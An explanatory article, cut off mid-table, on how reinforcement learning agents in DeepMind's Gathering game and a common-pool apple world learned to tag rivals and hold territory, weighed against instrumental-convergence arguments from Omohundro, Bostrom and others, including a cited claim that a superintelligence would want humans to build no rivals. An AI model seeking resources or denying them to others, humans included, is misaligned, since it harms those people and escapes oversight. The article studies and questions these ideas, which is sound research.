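# Emergent resource competition and denial in multi-agent reinforcement learning

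## What the cases are, and the two explanations of them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error in a shared world. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number it receives as it acts. In several experiments, agents have learned to shoot rivals and take their food, hold territory, or lock useful objects away, although the researchers gave no reward for those acts.

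An early and much-discussed case comes from DeepMind. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents in a small grid world called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks up, and the apple then takes time to grow back. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed number of steps. The researchers call this tagging, and it earns no points. When apples were scarce, the agents still learned to tag each other.

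Some readers see these results as a small example of a general tendency for capable agents, whatever their goals, to compete for resources unless something prevents it. Others see two programs that learned what earned reward in an environment with one food supply, a beam and no penalty for firing it. Choosing between these explanations depends on the details of what the agents were trained on, so the basics of their training come first.

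### How an agent learns an act that earns nothing

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. A simple policy would be "step towards the nearest apple". Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Most training methods discount later reward, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, the default in Gathering, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and when γ is 0.9 it is worth almost nothing.

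Discounting matters here because tagging costs something now and brings apples later. Suppose that stopping to aim costs an agent *c* apples, and that with the other agent gone for *N* steps it collects *d* extra apples per step. Tagging pays when

$$d\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N) > c.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent loses one apple while aiming, the agent it tags is gone for 25 steps, and it picks one extra apple every ten steps during that absence. The discounted value of the extra apples is about 2.2 at γ = 0.99, so tagging is worthwhile, but only about 0.84 at γ = 0.9, which is less than the apple lost. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, *d* is zero and tagging wastes time at any discount factor. Leibo and colleagues saw this general pattern in their trained agents.

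The agents work none of this out in advance. Each one keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the discounted reward that follows from action *a* in situation *s*. Early in training it acts at random, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the situation that came next, and α sets the size of the correction. Firing the beam brings *r* = 0. But if a random shot removes the other agent, the next situation tends to lead to apples, so the γ max term is large and the estimate for firing goes up. Over millions of steps, this is enough for the agent to learn to fire. Researchers call such behaviour instrumental because it carries no reward itself but leads to reward later. Walking towards an apple is instrumental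 in the same sense, and the update rule treats the two alike.

The two agents in Gathering are also independent learners. Each learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other is learning. "Rival" is therefore a label applied by an observer, and an agent can learn to shoot without having any internal state that corresponds to hostility.

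Other experiments use self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves, as some chess programs do. The opponent improves along with the learner, so a strategy that works at one point in training can fail later, once the opponent has learned to counter it.

Two ideas from game theory describe where such training may settle. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Two drivers who both keep to the left are in a Nash equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues give the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect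 get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to cooperation (4 against 3) and to defection (1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players would get more if both cooperated. If defecting corresponds to tagging, two agents can end up tagging each other even though both would be better off if neither did.

The Stag Hunt has a different structure. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The best response to cooperation is therefore to cooperate, and the best response to defection is to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one two learners reach may depend on what each happened to see the other do early in training. So when agents finish training in conflict,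 the game may also have allowed other stable results.

### What "not rewarded" can mean

Resource denial is any action that keeps another agent from a resource, by removing, excluding or trapping the agent or by locking the resource away. Reports of these experiments often stress that nobody rewarded the agents for it. This can be true in two very different situations, and people sometimes say it loosely in a third.

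In Gathering, each agent is rewarded for the apples it collects, so one agent's loss is not a direct gain for the other. Most games of this sort are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so anything that hurts the opponent raises an agent's own score, even though the reward function has no term for denial. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is an example, since one team scored when the other failed.

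In the remaining situation, the game rewards denial directly by awarding points for a hit, a kill or a capture. An agent that learns to shoot in such a game has learned the behavior its designers rewarded.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a successful tag makes the other agent miss 5 apples. The tagger gains 3 of them if apples are scarce, but none if they are plentiful.

| What the agent scores | Value of a tag, apples plentiful | Value of a tag, apples scarce |
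|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards: its own apples | 0 | +3 |
| Zero-sum: its own apples minus the other's | +5 | +8 |
| Paid denial: its own apples plus 1 per tag | +1 | +4 |

Scarcity, meaning a supply too small for every agent to collect as fast as it could alone, raises the value of a tag under all three rules. When apples are plentiful, a tag is worth nothing with separate rewards, but the agent still has a reason to shoot under the other two rules. An experiment with separate rewards is therefore the most direct test of the claim that competition grows out of ordinary goals. A zero-sum experiment can still show which methods of denial agents discover, but its reward rule sets their interests against each other from the start.

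The boundary between separate rewards and a zero-sum game is less firm than it looks in the table. A designer who fixes the supply of a resource partly creates the conflict over it. If two agents always eat a hundred apples between them, every apple that one misses goes to the other, so their separate rewards behave like opposed ones.

### Default convergence

The general claim is older than the experiments. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". He explained in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which he expected to steal resources unless its designers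 took great care. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) restates the argument and adds that systems have a motive to take what other agents hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument predicts that agents will go after resources by whichever method is easiest, and in Gathering they have a beam but no way to trade.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argued that resource acquisition is one such aim because, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose and gathering more takes less and less effort. Acquisition then stays worthwhile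 even when each extra unit adds very little. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recheck that it had made 32.

Bostrom's argument for resource acquisition is conditional. Gathering more may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to acquire resources, lack the technology to turn them into something useful, or compete with others of similar power. His strongest conclusion, unlimited acquisition, concerns a single superintelligence with no serious rival, and he wrote that uncertainty about rivals complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. Nearly all the multi-agent experiments pit agents against equals, so they test the part of the argument about which Bostrom was least sure, which makes it awkward to cite them as confirmation.

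Later statements tend to drop the conditions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, states that resource acquisition appears in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives". *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly extends the reasoning to denial. It argues that a superintelligent system would prefer that humans build no others, because a competitor might force it to divide the universe's resources.

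Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's formulation moves from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The objection has force against predictions about systems with many values, but much less against the agents in Gathering, which have one source of reward and nothing to weigh against it. They will pursue almost anything useful that training finds. This makes them clean demonstrations but poor stand-ins for any system that cares about more than one thing.

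### The environment-specific explanation

On the rival account, agents learned denial because it earned them more reward under one particular environment and reward function, and the result is no evidence about other environments. Denial in Gathering required an action that removes the other agent, an absence long enough to exploit, apples that regrow slowly enough, a discount factor high enough for the delayed gain to matter, and no punishment for firing. If any one of these were missing, denial might not increase reward. Leibo and colleagues made the regrowth time and the length of the absence adjustable to find out when conflict appears. They were studying social dilemmas and made no claim about advanced AI systems in general.

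They also used "default" to mean what agents learn most readily, and this changed from one game to the next, which weakens the general claim. In Gathering, the peaceful policy is easier to learn, since picking apples hardly depends on the other agent, while shooting requires aim. In Wolfpack, their second game, two agents hunt a prey and earn more for catching it together, but the uncooperative policy of hunting alone is easier to learn.

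The two explanations are hard to separate when denial increases an agent's reward. Default convergence predicts that a competent learner in a scarce world with a beam will use the beam. The environment-specific explanation predicts the same, because a competent learner learns to do whatever increases its reward. If beam use has a probability of about 0.9 under both explanations, observing it doesn't change the odds between them. An agent that failed to shoot would not help much either, since the most likely reason would be that it had not learned the game well.

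The disagreement is about how many goals and environments make denial useful. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls a strategy convergent if it contains the best policies for most goals that can be described compactly. An experiment with one reward function in one grid world covers a single goal in a single environment, and the researchers chose both. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly argues that mathematical proofs give the general claim of convergence only limited support when they rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. Results from a trained agent rely on such assumptions even more, because the agent has one fully specified goal and one fully specified environment.

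### A tactic or a drive

An agent that reliably shoots its rivals may have learned a tactic, a response that fits the conditions of its training. Or it may have learned something closer to a drive, a tendency that it carries into new situations, including ones where shooting no longer brings reward. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from training scores, because both lead to the same shots in the training environment.

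Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull of the kind that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people file tax returns, and filing serves many goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. On his account, an agent works out convergent aims from its situation, so its behaviour should change as soon as the situation does. He therefore warned that a system that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop when it no longer does. By the same logic, an agent that shoots only because apples are scarce should stop once they are plentiful, if it is reasoning from its situation.

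Trained networks sometimes keep using a means that served the goal in training after it has stopped doing so. Thorstad recounts two cases from 2022. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were abundant. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and went on to deforest new environments. The word "drive" suggests this kind of carry-over, but here it came from habit, not from a calculation that more keys or timber would be useful. An agent that kept shooting in a world full of apples would show the same fault. It would be poor evidence for Omohundro's argument, which concerns systems that pursue resources because resources help.

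Thorstad doubts that such failures will scale, since the agents were very simple and broader training should make the failures less likely. He bases this partly on the fact that GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, rejected the key-hoarding strategy when he described it. That shows the model could recognise the mistake in a description, but finding out how a system acts in the situation itself, with reward at stake, requires testing it there.

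## Aggression under scarcity in the Gathering game

### The rules and the learners

Gathering takes place on a two-dimensional grid, and an episode lasts 1,000 time steps, or frames. In each frame, an agent steps in one of four directions, turns left or right, fires its beam, or stands still. It sees the grid up to 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to each side, and always sees itself as blue and its opponent as red. A collected apple reappears after *N*<sub>apple</sub> frames. The beam travels straight ahead, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for *N*<sub>tagged</sub> frames.

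Leibo and colleagues trained agents under many combinations of *N*<sub>apple</sub> and *N*<sub>tagged</sub>. Apples are scarce when *N*<sub>apple</sub> is large. A large *N*<sub>tagged</sub> increases the penalty for losing a fight. They call *N*<sub>tagged</sub> the "conflict cost", although it also sets how long the winner has the apples to itself.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the agent's view and outputs the estimate *Q* for each of the eight actions. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent stored its most recent experience, 100,000 steps by default, and learned from random samples of it. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% during training, which lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

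These networks choose each action from the current view alone, so an agent cannot remember whether the other agent shot at it earlier in the episode. It can retaliate or return a favour only if the evidence is still in view.

### What the trained agents did

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired the beam divided by the time both agents were in the game. Agents trained with scarce apples and long removals had a high rate of beam use. The rate was lower where apples were plentiful or removals were short, and agents did not learn to tag at all when apples were very abundant. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate changed later, it almost always rose.

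The beam-use rate is a rough measure that counts every shot, including misses. An agent that explores 10% of the time by picking among eight actions fires on about one frame in eighty by chance, so a low rate need not reflect a learned tactic. As Leibo and colleagues describe it, the rate also counts all beam actions in a period but divides only by the time when both agents are present. Shots fired while the other agent is removed would therefore raise the rate, most of all where removals are long. This distortion is probably small because an agent alone has little reason to fire.

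Scarcity may have raised beam use partly by giving agents idle time, and not only by making it more valuable to remove a rival. When apples are scarce, an agent often has nothing to pick, so it loses almost nothing by firing. The effect of *N*<sub>tagged</sub> is evidence that idle time isn't the whole explanation, because a longer removal makes a successful tag worth more without giving an agent more spare frames while its rival is present.

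### What a tag is worth

A simple calculation, made here for illustration and not taken from Leibo and colleagues, puts the gain and the cost side by side. Let apples appear at a steady *s* per frame, and let *h* be the most that one agent can pick per frame. While both agents are present they split the supply, so each gets min(*h*, *s*/2). An agent alone gets min(*h*, *s*). Removing the rival for 25 frames therefore brings

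$$25 \times [\min(h, s) - \min(h, s/2)]$$

extra apples. The 25 frames come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), a study of a related game in which the apples are a renewable stock.

Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two frames (*h* = 0.5). If apples appear at a rate of *s* = 0.4 per frame, an agent alone collects all 0.4, while an agent with a rival collects 0.2. Tagging the rival out for 25 frames therefore gains 25 × 0.2 = 5 apples. If *s* = 1.2, both agents already pick as fast as they can, so tagging gains nothing.

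Those five apples arrive over 25 frames, so discounting reduces their value. If the first frame counts in full and each later frame counts γ times as much as the one before, they are worth about 4.4 apples at γ = 0.99 and about 1.9 at γ = 0.9.

The gain alone gives a misleading picture of extreme scarcity. At *s* = 0.1 the tag brings only 1.25 apples, which might suggest that agents should stop fighting when there is almost nothing to fight over. But the apples an agent gives up while aiming also shrink. Suppose aiming takes 5 frames, and leave discounting aside:

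| Apples per frame (*s*) | Gain from 25 frames alone | Apples lost in 5 frames of aiming | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | +1.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.25 | −1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

When one agent could eat the whole supply (*s* at or below *h*), the gain from tagging and the loss from aiming shrink together as supply falls, and tagging gives a net gain whenever the removal lasts longer than the aiming. When *s* rises above *h*, the gain falls while the loss keeps rising, and with these numbers tagging stops giving a net gain at about *s* = 0.83. A removal of 100 frames raises this limit to about 0.95, while a removal of 5 frames, which is no longer than the aiming, never gives a net gain. The calculation reproduces the direction of both effects that Leibo and colleagues found.

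The calculation omits several features of the real game. Apples return on a timer that starts when someone picks them, so the supply is not steady. Shots can also miss and, most importantly, the rival can shoot back.

### Sequential social dilemmas

To handle two agents that can both shoot, Leibo and colleagues defined what they call a sequential social dilemma. The definition starts from the ordinary two-player kind, in which each player either cooperates or defects, and four payoffs describe the outcomes. *R* is what each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* is what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* (the "temptation") and the cooperator gets *S* (the "sucker" payoff). The game is a social dilemma if:

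1. *R* > *P*: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*: a player would sooner cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. *T* > *R*, or *P* > *S*, or both. Leibo and colleagues call *T* > *R* greed, since it pays to exploit a cooperator. They call *P* > *S* fear, since defecting is the better reply to a defector.

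The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken all qualify. In Chicken, each player would like to defect, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

| Game | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

In these games cooperating is a single move. Gathering has no such move. An agent is peaceful or aggressive over hundreds of frames, and to some degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They choose a measure of social behaviour, here the beam-use rate, and two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold cooperates, one above the higher threshold defects, and one in between does neither. The payoffs are then long-run discounted rewards. For example, *T* is what a defecting policy expects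 to collect, from a given starting state, when it shares the world with a cooperating one:

$$T(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here *s* is the starting state, *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the defector's reward *t* steps later, and 𝔼 stands for the average over everything left to chance. *R*, *S* and *P* follow the same pattern with the policies paired differently. A game is a sequential social dilemma if it has at least one state for which the four payoffs satisfy the four inequalities.

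These payoffs cannot be computed by hand for a grid world, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them from play. They treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They drew policies from the two groups, matched them in every combination for an episode, and recorded the rewards in a two-by-two table. They repeated this for each setting of *N*<sub>apple</sub> and *N*<sub>tagged</sub> until the averages settled.

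Some settings produced no dilemma. Where the inequalities held, the game was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both motives were present. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple, and fear from the chance of being removed. Leibo and colleagues explain that fighting back against an aggressor earns more than staying peaceful (*P* > *S*) because two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

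With these simplified numbers, mutual aggression does the most joint damage when apples are moderately scarce. At *s* = 0.8, two peaceful agents collect 0.4 apples per frame each. If they take turns removing each other so that only one is in the game at a time, that one collects 0.5 and the other nothing, an average of 0.25 each. At *s* = 0.4, a single agent can eat every apple, so taking turns still yields an average of 0.2 each, the same as peace, and the only loss is the time spent aiming. Under severe scarcity, aggression therefore mainly redistributes the apples between the agents.

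A "cooperator" in these tables is an agent trained where shooting brought no advantage. It may never have learned to aim, so the label doesn't mean that it can shoot but refrains. The payoff table records what happens when a shooter meets a non-shooter, which is enough to classify the game, but it doesn't show whether two agents that both know how to use the beam could settle into not using it.

### Patience, stored experience and network size

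Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the environment the same. More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, tagged more, which fits the calculation above. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to tag.

Patience has the opposite effect in some other games. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed self-interested learners in a repeated donation game, where a player can give the other a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. They proved that a strategy which cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good, is stable under learning when the discount factor γ exceeds *c*/*b*. A more forgiving strategy, which returns to cooperation after both players have defected, needs γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, these thresholds are one third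 and one half.

Two differences from Gathering account for the reversal. In the donation game, defecting brings an immediate reward and later punishment, so a patient player has more to lose by it. In Gathering, an aggressive agent gives up immediate reward to gain more later. Patience therefore favours whichever behaviour is rewarded later, whether peaceful or aggressive. The donation players also observe what both did in the previous round, so they can reward and punish each other, whereas the Gathering agents see only the present frame.

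Agents were less aggressive when each stored a million steps of past experience instead of 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other agent's behaviour helps with dodging more than with aiming, so agents become harder to tag. This is plausible, but the beam-use rate can't confirm it because it counts only shots. A larger store also holds older experience, so an agent learns partly from how its rival used to behave, which could also reduce aggression.

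Larger networks tagged more than smaller ones at every level of scarcity, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work. This result attracted the most interest. If network size stands for capability, it looks like small-scale support for the idea that more capable agents compete harder.

The companion game, Wolfpack, contradicts that reading. When either of the two hunting agents, the wolves, touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each receives more if both are within that distance. The rule reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Increasing the bonus for joint captures or the sharing distance led to more hunting together. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. The estimated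 payoffs included all three classic dilemmas, whereas Gathering had mostly produced one. Larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack.

Leibo and colleagues explain both results by arguing that the harder policy needs a larger network. They call peace the "default" in Gathering and lone hunting the default in Wolfpack because these policies are easier. To learn to tag a rival in Gathering, an agent must track the rival's position relative to its own heading, hit it twice, and associate those hits with the apples it collects later. Peaceful play can also require some coordination, because two agents collecting as efficiently as possible would need to avoid heading for the same apple.

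So extra capacity moved agents towards the harder policy in each game, which was shooting in Gathering and teamwork in the other. This undermines any simple rule that more capable agents fight more. But a small network may be peaceful under scarcity only because it can't learn to be aggressive, and a larger one could learn. The comparison covers only two network sizes, both tiny by later standards, so it would be rash to extrapolate to smaller or larger networks.

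### What the design can establish

Leibo and colleagues controlled the regrowth time and kept the reward, the map and the learning method fixed, so within the game, the change in regrowth time caused the difference in shooting. Observational studies of animals or human conflicts can rarely isolate a cause this clearly.

It is harder to say why any particular agent fired. Both agents were learning at the same time, and the payoff tables include incentives for both greed and fear, so agents with a high rate of beam use could be attacking to get apples or attacking first because the other agent is dangerous. Training one agent against a partner that never fires would separate the two motives, because any remaining shooting would come from greed.

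It is also unclear whether the agents learned to shoot only when it helped them or acquired a more general tendency to shoot. To estimate payoffs, Leibo and colleagues had policies trained under scarcity play in settings with more apples. These matches come close to testing the question, but the researchers used them to classify each setting as a type of game and did not report whether the agents kept shooting when it no longer increased their reward.

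"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" limits its model to the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to deliberation. Its agents' learning method belongs to a family that psychologists regard as a candidate theory of animal habit. DeepMind's summary more loosely describes trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. If habit is the better description, the result offers less support to Omohundro and Bostrom, whose arguments concern systems that work out what would be useful.

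### Reuse of the game and of the definition

Later papers have adapted the definition for use beyond Gathering. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the inequalities separately for each player, so that they also cover dilemmas in which the players face different payoffs. For larger groups, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version based on two curves, the average reward of cooperators and the average reward of defectors, each as a function of how many agents cooperate. Fear then means that defecting brings a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

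SocialJax is a set of nine grid worlds rewritten to run quickly on graphics chips. It does not include Gathering. The closest game in the set is a version of the renewable-apples game in which agents can guard a room by zapping intruders. Guo and colleagues trained their cooperators on a shared team reward and their defectors on individual rewards, whereas the peaceful agents of 2017 had no incentive to look after the group. Six of the nine worlds showed mainly fear and three mainly greed. Gathering usually shows a mixture of both, so it is not typical of the worlds that researchers now use for this purpose.

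The estimation method is also still in use. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that in a two-agent game with renewable apples, each agent receives about 0.3 when both show restraint and 0.06 when both stun each other and over-harvest. It again classifies the result as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply the many-player definition to worlds where language models play under hidden rules that change between episodes.

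The name "Gathering" has also been used for a game with different rules. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, use it for the renewable-apples game, in which apples regrow faster when more of them are nearby. They built on HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, an open-source environment "in the style of" DeepMind's game, and had to correct a flaw in its code. Two agents could tag each other in the same frame, and some learned to keep doing so, a stable outcome that left both locked out and without any reward.

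Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, kept the game's original apple timer but replaced trained networks with programs written by language models. There were ten players, apples took 25 frames to regrow, and removed players stayed out for 25 frames. Some programs fought and others divided the territory, depending on the feedback the model received. All ten players ran the same program, though, and Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, points out that this turns the dilemma into a problem of joint coordination. A program that shoots its rivals is shooting copies of itself, and the model that wrote it is judged on the average across players. This favors peace for reasons that did not apply to the separate learners of 2017.

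None of these works repeats the original sweep over scarcity and removal time with agents that learn separately. Computing time is no longer an obstacle. Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax trains agents at least 50 times faster than the standard software it replaces and completes a billion steps of a simple two-player world within three hours. At that pace, the 40 million steps behind each Gathering result would take about seven minutes.

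## Excluding rivals from a shared renewable resource

In Gathering, a picked apple comes back after a fixed time, however much the agents eat. In fisheries and pastures, by contrast, overuse reduces what grows back. These are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage, so self-interested users tend to exhaust the resource, which economists call the tragedy of the commons.

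Perolat and colleagues built a grid world with this property in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and again gave the agents a beam for tagging each other. Early in training the agents tagged each other less and less. They then harvested so efficiently that the apples ran out. After they took up tagging again, the apples recovered.

### A resource that agents can destroy

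Twelve agents collect apples on a large open map in episodes of 1,000 steps. In each step, the chance that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is 0.1 with five or more apples, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. Once agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the map resets at the end of the episode.

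The beam removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. One hit is enough, whereas Gathering required two. Neither the shooter nor the target gains or loses reward directly. The agents are otherwise similar to those in Gathering. Each learns independently, using a small deep Q-network and a discount factor of 0.99.

In an invented example of how the regrowth rule creates a conflict, five apple spots form a plus sign, so each spot is within two squares of all the others.

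| Apples left standing | Empty spots | Chance that each regrows, per step | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent with the patch to itself does best by leaving three apples unpicked and picking each new one. It collects about 100 apples in an episode this way, compared with 5 if it eats everything at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, that steady supply is worth about 10 apples now, while eating the last three is worth 3.

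If *n* agents share the patch and all hold back, each one's share is worth 10/*n* apples. With four agents this is 2.5, less than the 3 apples that any of them could grab, and with twelve it is about 0.8. If even one agent is greedy, the others may get nothing by holding back. Removing rivals makes restraint worthwhile again, which gives agents a motive for tagging that they lacked in Gathering, where a rival could take the present apples but not destroy the source of future ones.

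Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent on a small map learned a sustainable route close to the best possible. They designed the larger map so that one agent could not deplete its resource but several agents together easily could. The conflict therefore depended on how many agents they put on the map.

### Four measures of a group

A single agent's reward is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. For *N* agents and an episode of *T* steps, where *R*<sup>*i*</sup> is the number of apples that agent *i* collects, they are averages over episodes of the following:

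- Efficiency, $U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R^i$, is the number of apples that the whole group collects per step.
- Equality, $E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$, is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount. With twelve agents it falls to about 0.08 when one of them takes everything.
- Sustainability, $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i$, uses the average step *t*<sup>*i*</sup> at which agent *i* collects its apples. Steady harvesting through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500. A group that harvests steadily but runs out of apples at step 500 scores about 250.
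- Peace, $P = \frac{1}{T}\left(NT - \sum_i\sum_t I^i_t\right)$, is the average number of agents in the game, where *I*<sup>*i*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if agent *i* is out at step *t* and 0 otherwise. It is 12 when nobody tags, and every hundred tags lower it by 2.5.

The peace measure counts only removals, so it tracks successful denial more closely than the beam-use rate in Gathering does. The sustainability measure weights all agents equally, regardless of how much they eat, so one agent that harvests steadily throughout the episode barely raises the score if the other eleven run out of food early.

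### Collapse and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents moved at random at first and gradually learned to head for dense patches. Peace rose steadily, and Perolat and colleagues conclude that the agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to use it.

Part of that decline happened because agents explore less as training goes on, as they do in Gathering. The shots they fire by chance drop from one step in eight to one in eighty, so tagging would have become rarer even if the agents had learned nothing about it.

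Between about episodes 900 and 1,500, the agents became so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to regrow. In a typical episode at the worst of this period, they had eaten all the apples by about step 500. Every agent was worse off than at the start of training, when they moved at random, and they collected less than half as many apples.

Recovery began at around episode 1,500. Agents first learned to tag others when very few apples remained, which let them take apples the others would have eaten. They later tagged each other when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. Agents returned to tagging because they had learned that it now increased their reward. Random actions cannot explain the change, because their share does not increase during training.

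Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to tagging, which removes an agent for 25 steps and so leaves fewer agents harvesting at once. To test this, they reran the experiment with the beam disabled. The final sustainability was considerably lower, and agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Denial therefore helped protect the resource, although no agent was rewarded for protecting it.

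The recovery was modest. Fighting mostly reversed the losses that skilful harvesting had caused, and after thousands of episodes the group harvested only slightly more than it had at the start, when its members had barely begun to learn and wandered at random.

In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the agents made apples scarce themselves by learning to harvest, and then learned to fight over what was left. In Gathering, the researchers created the scarcity by changing a setting. The Perolat result is therefore somewhat better evidence for default convergence, although Perolat and colleagues still chose the regrowth rule, the beam and the group size of twelve.

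The spread of tagging to times of greater abundance could mean that agents kept tagging out of habit when it was no longer useful. Tagging can also be worthwhile when apples are plentiful, because a rival that strips a patch destroys its future growth. Testing the trained agents, without further training, on a map where overharvesting is impossible would help to separate these explanations. An agent that had learned to tag only to protect its supply should tag less there.

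### Territory and inequality

When all twelve agents could tag each other on the open map, tagging reduced the population. Perolat and colleagues then reran the experiment with only one agent able to tag, to see whether an agent with this advantage would go further and keep others out of a particular area.

The armed agent learned to hold a territory. In one typical episode, it kept the others out of a region in the lower left corner. It moved over a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents but collected more apples. The other eleven generally depleted the apples on the rest of the map, while the armed agent maintained a healthy stock in its own area. It was in effect a private owner, able to leave apples unpicked because no other agent could take them.

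The experiment with a single armed agent shows that excluding rivals can be beneficial, but no other agent could fight back. To study agents with equal abilities, the researchers armed all twelve again and put them on four new maps. Three had walls enclosing separate regions, and the fourth had the same apples but no interior walls. The researchers then checked whether the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes stayed ahead.

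| Map | Entrances to each region | Inequality | Did the early leader stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled regions, equal apples | One | Higher | Only for a time |
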